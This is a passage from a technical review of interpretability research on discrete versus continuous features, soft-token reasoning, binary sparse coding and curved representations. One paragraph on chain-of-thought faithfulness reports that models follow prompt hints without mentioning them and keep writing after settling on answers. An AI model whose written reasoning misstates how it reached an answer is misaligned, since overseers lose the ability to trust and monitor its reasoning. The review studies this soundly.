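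Their sorting program is also far simpler than the Transformer Program. At each step, it looks for the smallest number larger than the one it has just output. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this transformer outputs one number at a time, which makes sorting easier. The extracted programs are also less exact, since Huang and colleagues accept any program that matches the model's output on at least 90% of inputs, whereas a Transformer Program matches its hardened network on all of them.

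The method worked mainly on models that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Where the models generalised to the longer sequences, they extracted programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 artificial languages. They failed on the three algorithmic tasks and three languages where the models didn't generalise. So whether a small transformer has a short program may depend more on what it has learned than on whether its choices are hard. Friedman and colleagues trained their sorting program on sequences of at most eight tokens, so shortcuts were probably good enough. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, but think it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

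## Train with continuous reasoning steps and run with words

Language models also make discrete choices between one pass through the network and the next. When a model reasons step by step, it writes out a chain of thought before it answers. For each word (strictly, each token), it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, picks one, and takes that word's embedding as its next input. Attention gives later steps access to earlier hidden states, but each layer receives only what lower layers produced, so a result that appears at the top of the network reaches the next step only through the word the model picked. That word is a readable, discrete feature with perhaps 150,000 possible values.

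The model doesn't have to pick. It can feed itself a soft token, which is the average of all the word embeddings $e_i$, weighted by their probabilities $p_{t,i}$ at step $t$:

$$s_t=\sum_i p_{t,i}\,e_i$$

Suppose the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ordinary reasoning would pass on one of these embeddings, while the soft token is their weighted average, (0.6, 0.4). After reasoning, the model writes its answer in ordinary words. Coconut, a 2024 method, skips the vocabulary during reasoning and feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input.

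### What a vector can hold

A soft token can represent several candidate steps at once in a single vector, while a model that writes "add" has chosen one step and must backtrack if it was wrong. This advantage has been proved for one problem, finding whether a path connects two points in a network of $n$ points. A two-layer transformer can solve it in a number of continuous steps proportional to $n$, compared with $n^2$ for steps written in words.

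People and other programs can check reasoning written in words. In *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, Jain and Rappazzo (2025) trained a small model to reason with mixtures of words and reported gains of 5–35% on 7 of 10 reasoning tasks. They acknowledged that this makes it difficult to reward the content of the reasoning, for example by having a second model judge it. They suggested drawing one word from each mixture and judging those words, but this would leave out whatever else the mixtures carried.

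It is also doubtful that language models use the extra room. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, gave soft tokens to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained on words. (By "superposition" they mean several candidate steps in one vector, rather than overlapping features.) When they replaced a soft token with its most likely word at regular intervals, the hidden states hardly changed (average cosine similarity 0.996). Most mixtures already put nearly all their weight on one word. The average entropy was about that of a choice between two words with probabilities of 95% and 5%, and the more even mixtures often combined prepositions or punctuation marks.

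Training on continuous steps didn't always help. A GPT-2 model that the team fine-tuned with Coconut got 99% of logic puzzles right with or without its continuous steps. Only small models trained from scratch depended on them. In a two-layer model, removing the steps cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. That model's hidden states gave weight to several possible next steps.

### Adding noise so that the model can explore

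These experiments don't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from a reward for its final answers. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on soft reasoning hundreds of steps long, without worked solutions to copy.

Reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ, so that it can favour the better ones. Picking words at random provides this, but a soft token is completely determined by the prompt and the steps before it. Butt and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to each soft token, somewhat smaller than the embeddings themselves:

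$$\tilde s_t=s_t+\sigma\,\epsilon_t$$

The noise also gives every step a probability density, which the score-function method requires. The model minimises the average over its attempts of

$$-R(a)\,\big(\log\pi(\tilde s)+\log\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\big)$$

where $R(a)$ is the reward for answer $a$, and $\pi$ is the probability (or density) that the model assigns. For the noisy steps,

$$\log\pi(\tilde s)=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t\lVert\tilde s_t-s_t\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

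Suppose noise turns the soft token (0.6, 0.4) into (0.7, 0.2). If the attempt scores higher than is usual among the other 31 attempts at the same problem, training moves the mixture towards (0.7, 0.2), with more "add" and less "multiply". If it scores lower, training moves the mixture the other way. A correct answer scores 100, a wrong answer in the requested format scores 10, and anything else scores 0.

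The team compared three kinds of training. Hard training picks ordinary words at random. Soft training uses noisy mixtures at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the 0.6 and 0.4 in the example to 0.69 and 0.31. Fuzzy training lowers the temperature almost to zero, so each step is nearly a single word plus noise.

### What soft training changed

They trained two Llama models and one Qwen model, with 3 or 8 billion weights, on one of three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) or DeepScaleR (a larger, harder collection). They tested every model on GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and OlympiadBench, which is harder still.

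Each cell in the table gives pass@1 and then pass@32. Pass@1 is the share of MATH-500 problems that the model solves in one attempt when it always picks the most likely word. Pass@32 is the share that it solves at least once in 32 attempts when it picks words randomly. All the models reason in ordinary words here, however they were trained.

| Model and training problems | Before training | Hard training | Fuzzy training | Soft training |
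|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 38.0 / 82.0 | 34.6 / 72.4 | 42.6 / 83.2 | 43.5 / 84.8 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 48.5 / 81.5 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.6 / 78.1 | 46.5 / 83.3 | 44.7 / 80.6 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 44.4 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 45.4 | 44.6 / 83.1 | 44.7 / 83.9 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 29.0 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 83.6 | 58.1 / 84.4 | 54.7 / 84.4 |

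Butt and colleagues describe pass@1 as broadly equal across the three methods, which overstates how well soft training did. Across the three tests, soft training beat hard training in all six comparisons where the model had trained on GSM8K, but lost all nine where it had trained on MATH or DeepScaleR, often by 3 to 5 points. Fuzzy training came closer to matching hard training.

The pass@32 result is more consistent, with soft training beating hard training in 14 of 15 comparisons. Most of this lead arose because hard training pushed the Llama models' pass@32 below its starting value on every test, while soft training usually kept it or raised it by a few points. The team suggests that hard training makes a model overconfident, so its 32 attempts resemble one another. Consistent with this, hard training made the Llama models' choice of words much less varied. It also lowered the probability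 they gave to correct answers on ARC, a set of science questions, although their accuracy there hardly changed. A higher sampling temperature might restore some of the lost variety, so the pass@32 gap may partly reflect the choice of temperature.

### Running the same model both ways

The researchers also ran every trained model with words, fuzzy tokens and soft tokens. Words generally did best, even for models trained on soft tokens. At pass@1, soft-trained models did at least as well with words as with soft tokens in 14 of 15 comparisons, though the differences were usually small. At pass@32, they did better with words in all 15, by 1 to 9 points. The two methods also differ in their source of randomness (random word choice versus Gaussian noise), so some of the advantage may come from random word choice producing more varied attempts.

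So switching from soft to hard steps did not reduce performance, and there was no discretisation gap like the one in logic gate networks. Developers can run the finished model with standard software and read its reasoning.

The fuzzy results suggest that the benefit comes mainly from training with noise. A fuzzy token carries almost no information about a second candidate, yet fuzzy training preserved pass@32 about as well as soft training did. A model that has learned to reason from slightly wrong embeddings should also work well with exact ones. But with about nine times the usual noise, fuzzy training on GSM8K lowered the smaller Llama model's score on that test from 71% to 65%.

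### Methods that keep the vectors at run time

Two later papers report that models do better when they keep using continuous steps. In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) object to how Butt and colleagues add noise. Adding it to an embedding can produce a vector that no mixture of words could equal, such as (0.7, 0.2) above, whose shares don't add up to 1. Credit then can't be assigned to a particular word's probability during training. Their method instead adds Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities and forms the mixture with Gumbel-softmax, so every soft token remains a true mixture.

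Zheng and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning on words, using three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. On average across five mathematics tests, soft tokens scored higher by a negligible 0.13 points at pass@1 and by 2.19 points at pass@32.

The SofT-GRPO paper compares its results with Butt and colleagues' using only the earlier models' soft-token scores, which were weaker than their scores when reasoning in words. On pass@32, SofT-GRPO leads those soft-token scores by 83.4 to 77.9 on MATH-500 and by 97.7 to 95.2 on GSM8K. When the same earlier model reasons in words, it scores 80.6 and 98.0, so the lead roughly halves on MATH-500 and disappears on GSM8K. The earlier model was also limited to 512 tokens of reasoning, while SofT-GRPO's limit was 32,768 tokens for its whole output.

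*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws three words independently at each step and merges their embeddings. If all three draws are "add", the model gets the ordinary embedding for "add". If they differ, it gets a mixture. The probability of a merged step is the product of the probabilities of its draws, so reinforcement learning needs no extra noise. The method had the best pass@1 in 11 of 12 settings. With the 7-billion-weight model, it averaged 41.6% over six tests, compared with 37.7% for reinforcement learning on words.

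Most of that gain came from using merged tokens rather than from training. Before any reinforcement learning, the same model averaged 35.8% with plain words and 40.5% with merged tokens. The limit on response length probably explains much of this difference. Tang and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, and raising the limit to 5,120 lifted the plain-word average to 39.6%.

Both teams also tested an existing soft-token method, which uses Gumbel noise, on the same untrained 7-billion-weight model. Their pass@1 scores make the effect of length much clearer:

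| Test | Words, limit 4,096 | Soft tokens, limit 4,096 | Words, limit 32,768 | Soft tokens, limit 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 20.3 | 55.7 | 55.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.0 | 19.1 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 42.4 | 47.9 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 76.5 | 93.6 | 93.3 |

Soft tokens raised scores by 3 to 6 points on each test under the short limit, but made almost no difference under the long one. Other settings may have differed between the two teams, but most likely continuous steps help a model finish sooner. That is useful when computation is limited, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

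The three papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Butt and colleagues compared different ways of running the same trained model. The main comparisons in the other two papers change both the training and the way of running, because they compare soft-trained models using soft steps with word-trained models using words. A direct test would run a SofT-GRPO or Multiplex model with ordinary words under the same length limit. Until somebody reports such a test, the finding that words work best at run time holds for the models that Butt and colleagues trained but is unproven for these newer methods.

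Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) move further from words in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*. During reasoning, they replace the vocabulary with a smaller set of vectors that start as word embeddings and then change freely in training. On a 1.5-billion-weight model, this raised average pass@32 to 86.2%, compared with 82.4% for reinforcement learning on words, but pass@1 was lower, at 57.3% compared with 61.3%. The steps are also harder to read, since the vectors no longer have to match any words. Even true mixtures of word embeddings can be puzzling, such as the steps Zheng and colleagues found that gave high weight to both "Yeah" and "No".

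### Why the continuous version was harder to train

Reasoning in continuous steps has been harder to train than reasoning in words, whereas in the networks described earlier, replacing discrete choices with smooth ones made training easier. When Butt and colleagues began, reinforcement learning on words was already standard, but continuous reasoning had been limited to very short chains or to models not trained for it.

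One cause is the length of the chain. If every step is smooth, gradients can in principle flow back through them all, but the computer has to store and process the whole sequence. This limited Coconut to six continuous steps. Coconut also needed correct written solutions to imitate and a gradual schedule for replacing their words with vectors. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026), a later method, avoids the long chain by computing all its soft tokens in one parallel pass over a correct solution. It mixes them with the embeddings of the correct words, and the finished model runs with ordinary words.

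Reinforcement learning avoids the long backward pass, but it needs randomness, which soft tokens lack. Sampling words already provides this randomness and an exact probability for each choice, which is all the score-function gradient needs. Comparing many attempts at the same problem reduces the gradient's variance, and a pretrained model answers correctly often enough for the comparison to be informative.

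The other cause is that these models were trained entirely on words. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal mixtures of random words to Pythia-1B, a small language model, at successive stages of its original training. Early on, the final layer's output was spread across many words, but as training went on, it increasingly concentrated on one. Zheng and colleagues saw a related problem when they made their soft tokens slightly softer by raising the Gumbel temperature from 0.1 to 0.25. Training collapsed, and they suspect this was because the inputs were unlike any the model had learned to handle.

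So discrete features are unstable to train only when a network has to learn what its codes mean while it learns to choose among them, as with a new codebook or a layer of logic gates. A pretrained language model has already learned to use words, so the smooth mixture is the unfamiliar input. Training stability depends on whether useful feedback reaches each choice and whether the rest of the network can use the values it receives, and here words do better than smooth mixtures on both counts.

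### Do the written steps show the computation?

Running with words gives people something to read, but the model may have reached its answer in another way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and that some keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Written steps tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to get the answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites findings that answers depend more on the written steps for computationally heavy problems and in models tuned for reasoning, while larger untuned models tend to bypass them. An unmentioned hint doesn't prove that the steps are unfaithful, because the model may have had too little room to write everything down, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. The same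 paper cautions that checking the steps against a few internal signals covers only part of the computation. That limit would also apply to *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), which compares the written steps with J-space readings of the hidden states. Written reasoning on a hard problem is therefore decent evidence of some of the steps a model used, but weak evidence that nothing else influenced the answer. Difficult mathematics is a favourable case, but Butt and colleagues measured accuracy and variety, not faithfulness, so we don't know whether soft training makes the written steps more or less faithful.

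## Whether meaning lies in which features are on or in how strongly

A word in a chain of thought is either there or not, but most hidden features also have a strength. Researchers disagree about how much information that strength carries. If a feature for legal language means the same thing at 0.3 as at 3, rounding it to "on" loses nothing and leaves people less to explain. If its strength does carry information, an on/off version has to either drop that information or move it into other features.

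A feature's strength could measure an amount, such as how deeply a list is nested, which a reader can learn to interpret. But weak activations could also mean something unrelated to what strong ones mean. The feature's name would then be wrong for part of its range, much as a soft concept's probability can leak information that its name doesn't cover.

### Softmax linear units

An early attempt to make neurons more readable ran into this problem. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation rule in a transformer's MLP blocks with

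$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax turns a layer's sums into positive shares that add up to 1, and each unit's activation is its sum multiplied by its share. If one unit has a sum of 4 and three others have 0, the first unit's activation is about 3.8. If all four have a sum of 1, each activation is 0.25. This shrinks a feature spread over many units much more than a feature with its own unit, which should discourage superposition.

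Members of the team then judged neurons without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading the passages where it was most active, and counted it as interpretable if a single explanation fit at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the new rule raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In a 64-layer model with 50 billion weights, it raised the share from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60.

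On its own, the new rule made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a layer's values to a standard average and spread, restored the lost performance. But normalisation can also undo the rule's shrinking of values. Suppose a feature spreads over four units as (1, −1, 1, −1). The rule shrinks it to (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and layer normalisation then restores (1, −1, 1, −1). Someone who reads the values before normalisation sees weak activity that seems safe to ignore, but the next layer receives the full pattern.

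Elhage and colleagues found signs that their models did this. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. This was an informal check of one neuron, but the pattern would explain why normalisation restored the lost performance. The team later added a note that it had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, especially when researchers design a model to make those activations look clean.

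### Features with no strength

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried making the features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders either on or off, with no variation in strength. They had seen features whose weak activations didn't fit their names. One transcoder feature fired inside Python documentation strings over the top 70% of its activation range, but its weaker activations occurred in many other kinds of text.

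Their binary version adds one step after top-k selection:

$$\hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,B\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})\big)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $B$ turns every positive strength into 1. Suppose a feature writes in the direction (1.2, 1.6). An ordinary feature could write half or double that amount, but a binary one always writes (1.2, 1.6) when it is on. If the right amount is half of that, the output is off by a vector of length 1 unless other features correct it.

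The main tests used SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million weights, and three training runs for each setting. Most of the transcoders had a skip connection, a linear shortcut from input to output that can carry continuous information, so even the binary versions didn't have to express everything through on/off features.

As expected, the binary features reconstructed activations less accurately. Putting them into the model also did more damage to its next-token predictions.

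The researchers scored readability by having a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict the feature's activity, either for whole passages or for single highlighted tokens. The passages covered the feature's full range of strengths, which avoids the main weakness of the 2022 neuron ratings. On the highlighted-token test, binary transcoder features matched or beat continuous ones in every layer and at every number of active features.

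But that average gives a feature that fires once in ten thousand tokens the same weight as one that fires constantly. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each score by how often the feature fired, continuous features scored slightly higher than binary ones. In layer 9, the most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. Very frequent binary features tended to have low scores.

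A few features that fire often can greatly change the average score when features are weighted by how often they fire. If nine features score 0.9 and each fire on 1% of tokens, and a tenth scores 0.5 and fires on half, the plain average is 0.86 and the weighted average is 0.56.

### Where the information went

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information in weak activations moved into these frequent, unreadable features. They don't recommend binary features for most purposes. They also suggest that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove, though they say they can't prove it.

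The features with poor descriptions seem to matter to the model's predictions, so a reader can't dismiss them as noise. The team ranked the binary features in layer 9 by explanation score, divided them into groups that fired about equally often in total, and removed one group at a time. Removing almost any group did similar damage to the predictions, and only two groups with very high scores stood out.

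A less sweeping explanation is that the frequent features are quantities crudely rounded to on or off, rather than mixtures of unrelated meanings. Some quantities, such as how far a token is into a passage, have a value on every token. An on/off feature that separates high values from low ones would be on for about half of all tokens, and those tokens would seem to have nothing in common. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

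The result also differed on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, where binary features scored higher even after weighting, with 0.80 versus 0.66 on highlighted tokens and 0.70 versus 0.67 on whole passages. This was a single run, which isn't much evidence, but it means that the support for the negative conclusion comes from the smaller model.

All these scores are probably too high. One binary feature got perfect scores with a description about the verb "search" and its variants, yet it stayed off for several uses of those words. This didn't lower the scores because the test's negative examples were random passages, which rarely contain such uses.

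### Finding concepts with binary features

The best evidence for binary features comes from a probing test, in which a simple classifier must detect concepts using only a few features. The team ran the test before and after fine-tuning some of the transcoders so they would disturb the model's predictions less. The figures are average scores over three runs.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, trained with Gumbel-softmax | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
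|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

After fine-tuning, binary features scored higher in three of the four layers (77.3 to 74.5 in layer 27, for example) but lower in layer 0 (64.0 to 69.1). Quirke and colleagues write that binary features did worse before fine-tuning, but their figures show this only in layer 0.

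So discarding how strongly features are active doesn't necessarily make concepts harder to find, and in most layers it seems to help. However, the test only measures whether a concept is present, which suits on/off features. A test that measured how deeply a list was nested, or how warm a day was, might give different results.

The binary versions were also harder to train. The abrupt step from 0 to 1 required a straight-through estimator based on a sigmoid, and a softer sigmoid made training more stable. With Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, binary sparse autoencoders collapsed until they used almost none of their features, so the team switched to a different optimiser.

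Gumbel-softmax improved reconstruction but could make training unstable when combined with top-k selection. The team replaced top-k with a rule that divides the features into $k$ groups and picks the strongest in each. For example, if one group has strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 and the other has 0.3 and 0.1, top-k would keep 0.9 and 0.8, while the new rule keeps 0.9 and 0.3. Gumbel-softmax was designed for choosing one option from several, as the new rule does within each group, and training became reliable. This version also had no deficit in layer 0, so the loss of strength may not be why the other binary features did poorly there.

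### Converting sparse circuits to on/off

Gao and colleagues tested whether strength matters in the circuits of their weight-sparse transformers. They gave every node in a circuit just two permitted values, $\ell$ and $r$, and sent each activation to one of them:

$$\psi(x)=\begin{cases}\ell & \text{if } x<(\ell+r)/2\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a node's two values are 0.2 and 1.0, the threshold is their midpoint, 0.6, so an activation of 0.7 becomes 1.0 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.2. The team trained the two values while gradually replacing the original activations with these two-valued ones. All the circuits started with the same task loss, so the increase in each circuit's loss shows how much it depended on finer differences in activation strength.

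Many circuits still worked after the conversion. The results were noisy, but circuits were generally easier to convert when they came from models with more total weights, counting zeros, or more non-zero weights. However, having fewer non-zero weights makes circuits smaller, so a model with the smallest circuits may have nodes whose strengths need more explaining.

This could happen because circuit size counts nodes and connections, but not how many values each node can take. For example, one node with three levels can record whether the text is outside a list, inside a list or inside a nested list. Two on/off nodes can record the same thing, but they need more connections. A network with few weights might therefore store more information in each node. Gao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

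The same example shows that a feature can be readable without being on/off. A node in the researchers' bracket-counting circuit takes exactly those three values, and they could still understand it. They could also understand attention channels whose activations grow steadily through a text so that the model attends more to recent tokens. The strength of the bracket signal affects the model's output, as its errors on long lists showed. Rounding such a signal to on/off would remove information that a reader could have understood.

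### Days of the week on a circle

Some features may need more than one number. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes a search for features that don't split into separate single directions. It reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months of the year as circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days and months.

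A circle makes this kind of addition easy. With seven days spaced evenly, each day is a step of about 51 degrees. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Friday is four steps around, at about 206 degrees. Adding four days to Friday makes eight steps, which is one full turn plus one step, or Tuesday. The two coordinates of a point on the circle mean little separately, so a reader needs both to know the day.

Seven on/off features could name the days just as well, but they wouldn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, or explain why the addition works. They also couldn't represent positions between days, and the 2024 experiments suggest that the models' circles represent time as continuous.

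It is less clear what happens when a model is unsure of the day. The midpoint between Monday and Wednesday on the circle lies in the same direction from the centre as Tuesday, but only 62% as far out. If a model represented uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday this way, the direction alone would wrongly suggest Tuesday, and only the shorter distance would show the uncertainty. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), which revisits the weekday circle, examines uncertainty about the day in Llama 3.1 8B with 6,720 prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves."

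### Other curved representations

Researchers have since reported curves for many other quantities. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls them ubiquitous in language models (a manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent). In its experiments, moving hidden states gradually along such curves smoothly and predictably changed the models' colour names and descriptions of temperature. This effect is better evidence than the shape alone, because it shows that intermediate positions affect the output.

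*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tested whether two continuous properties can at least be read separately. The properties were the average $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of a distribution of numbers. If the model stored them independently, its average hidden state $c$ for each combination would follow

$$c(\mu,\sigma)\simeq c(\mu_0,\sigma_0)+u(\mu)+v(\sigma)$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are a reference point. With a reference average of 500 and spread of 100, the predicted hidden states didn't match the real ones. The effect of a change in spread therefore depends on the average, so a reader couldn't interpret the spread from a single fixed direction.

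Curves can also have many dimensions. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in models with around 100 billion weights. They found one in most of the open models they examined, and in the better cases could predict a celestial object's position with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. The Big Dipper is about 25 degrees across, so the map is rough. Decoding a map doesn't prove that the model uses it, though the map often became prominent when the model was asked what was near an object in the sky.

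*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model keeps a count to decide where to break a line of text. The count lies on a curve that ripples through a small number of dimensions. This curve is a compromise between a straight line, on which neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for every count, which would require too many dimensions. According to the paper, discrete features and their interactions can sometimes describe the same computation as a curve and its transformations. In such cases, people can choose whichever description is shorter.

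### Continuous positions that behave like switches

A network may represent even a continuous quantity with on/off features. Miao and colleagues expected their 3D-shape network to represent position with about three continuous features, one for each axis, but found many band-like features instead.

To test whether these features behaved like switches, the features were removed gradually, in steps of 5%, in 848,000 trials. The reconstruction error typically followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rising steeply and levelling off. A feature at 90% strength therefore often worked about as well as one at full strength.

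They suggest that training favours this because the gradient for a feature's direction is proportional to the feature's strength. A feature that is strong when present is therefore learned faster than a weak one. This explains why strong features might come to dominate, but not why a feature should have only two useful levels.

The S-shaped curves are better evidence than the bands, since a sparse autoencoder could cut a smooth quantity into bands by itself. But the curves could be steep even if the hidden feature is continuous, because the network's decoder has to classify each point in space as inside or outside the shape.

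### Features of the activations or features of the model

The sceptics' strongest argument is that nobody can tell which kind of feature a model uses by looking at its activations alone. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the patterns in a hidden state, from features of the model, which its later computations use. They give four examples of how the two can differ:

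- **Patterns in the data.** A network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but it treats them as independent. The curve appears in its activations even though the network makes no use of it.
- **The wrong pieces.** A sparse autoencoder divides a curve into 500 small segments, while the network uses 100 directions that cover most of the curve coarsely and a few important parts finely.
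- **Combined properties.** A network represents colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four features may instead learn "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", because this needs only one active feature per object instead of two.
- **Intermediate work.** A layer uses ten units to approximate $x^2$, and the next layer reads only one combination of them. Nothing in the ten activations marks that combination as special.

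A small version of the last example shows how this can mislead. Three units that compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2) can produce squares if the next layer weights them by 1, 2 and 2. For $x = 3$, this gives 3 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 9. A reader could correctly describe the units as responding to inputs above 0, 1 and 2 and still not discover that the network is computing a square, because the result depends on how strongly each unit responds.

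The argument also means that a smooth curve in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses continuous values, any more than a clean set of on/off features proves that it uses discrete ones. The steering experiments with colours and temperatures are therefore more informative than pictures of curves.

Some readers of the post objected that researchers can already change a feature and see whether the output responds as expected. One also argued that it hardly matters whether the model uses "red" and "square" or "red square", since the job is to translate its representations into terms we understand. Such a translation may be enough for someone who only wants to know which concepts are present, but it isn't enough for following the computation or predicting how the model will fail.

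The reply to this objection is that anyone who uses the model's later computations to choose features has accepted the post's main point. The reply recommends using information from several layers, or from the weights, to find features in the first place. It questions whether current transcoders and similar methods solve all four problems, and it concedes that the post's examples aren't conclusive. None of the examples shows how often these mistakes happen in large models. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, another sceptical post, challenges the broader assumption that every mechanism breaks down usefully into single directions with specific functions. A commenter there notes that the feature hypothesis was often too vague to disprove.

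### What would settle the question

The most direct test, taken from causal scrubbing, swaps a feature's strengths between prompts where it is on, such as 2.4 for 0.8. If these swaps never affect the model's behaviour, the model does not use the strength. If higher strengths steadily shift the behaviour in one direction, such as towards a deeper estimate of nesting, that would suggest the strength represents an amount. If different strengths cause unrelated changes, that would suggest the strength carries hidden content.

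The swaps would need to include weak activations, where both the 2022 neurons and the transcoder features had unexplained content. They should also cover many features, because the answer probably differs from one feature to another. The bracket signal looks like an amount, while many of the position features in the 3D network look more like switches.

Quirke and colleagues suggest training a sparse coder with a mixture of binary and continuous features, possibly letting the data determine the proportion. If most features could become binary without making the model's predictions worse, that would be strong evidence that meaning lies in which features are on. Researchers would still need to check whether the remaining continuous features clearly represented amounts or had merely collected what the binary ones left out.

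A fairer comparison would match binary and continuous coders on how well they preserve the model's predictions as well as on how many features are active. A binary feature can carry less information, so the binary coder might need more of them. The comparison would also use several runs on larger models, weight the explanation scores by how often features fire, and include near misses among the negative examples. If the very frequent features turned out to be rounded amounts, researchers could use continuous features for those amounts and keep the rest on/off.

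## Whether the cost of discreteness comes from training or from capacity

Discrete networks usually perform worse than continuous ones. This may be because training fails to find a good discrete solution that exists, and a better training method or a dense start could then close the gap. Or the discrete features may be unable to carry the information the task needs, in which case no training method would close it.

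Discreteness can reduce accuracy either because training fails to find a good solution or because the network lacks the capacity to represent one. A two-layer Transformer Program can reverse a string perfectly, but training doesn't find the program. If a hard concept bottleneck's list of concepts omits something the answer depends on, its accuracy is limited no matter how it is trained. Most cases are harder to classify. Although a successful training run proves that the network had enough capacity, a failed run is only weak evidence that it didn't, because another training method might have worked.

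### How much a set of codes can carry

With codebooks, people can at least count the capacity. A layer that picks $k$ codes from a codebook of $C$ can pass on one of $\binom{C}{k}$ different sets, so it carries at most

$$\log_2\binom{C}{k}\ \text{bits}$$

With three codes and $k = 2$, there are three possible pairs, or 1.6 bits. With 10,000 codes, the limit, rounded up, is 14 bits for one active code, 91 for eight and 804 for a hundred. Tamkin and colleagues compare this with a hidden state of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each, which holds 16,384 bits. The same state would still hold 4,096 bits at 4 bits per number.

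These bit counts are upper limits, and the codes reach theirs only if every possible set of codes is equally common. A dense hidden state probably doesn't need most of its bits, so the ratio of 16,384 to 91 exaggerates the lost capacity. Whether the codes have enough capacity depends on how many bits the task requires.

To predict the next digit in the state-machine task, the network needs either the current state (100 options, or 7 bits) or the previous state together with the digit after it (686 options, or 10 bits). A single code from a codebook of 10,000 could represent any of these options.

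### More codes, or easier training

Even so, the network did much better on this task when it could use more codes. All the codebook models in this table have codebooks on both the attention heads and the MLP blocks:

| Active codes | Codebook size | Most bits per codebook | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 14 | 63.65% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 40 | 76.32% |
| 16 | 20,000 | 185 | 91.53% |
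| 128 | 20,000 | 1,113 | 95.82% |
| No codebooks | – | – | 96.77% |

This pattern is consistent with a shortage of capacity, but the codebook size changed along with the number of active codes, so the table doesn't separate their effects. A single active code also had enough bits to identify the state. In the model with one active code, the second and third MLP blocks used 1,027 and 943 different codes, more than the combined total of 786 states and state-digit combinations.

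More active codes also make training easier. A sum of 128 codes can come much closer to the original activation than a single code, which reduces the error in the straight-through gradient, and more codes receive a gradient at each step. The rise from 63.65% to 95.82% could therefore come from capacity, training or both.

The number of bits may also be the wrong measure of capacity. For example, a head with one active code can't pass on an average of several tokens, so it passes on the code nearest to that average. The network might have enough bits to represent every state and still be unable to compute which state it is in.

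The unused codes are a sign that training matters. If capacity were the only problem, leaving them out from the start should make no difference, but doing so lowered accuracy.

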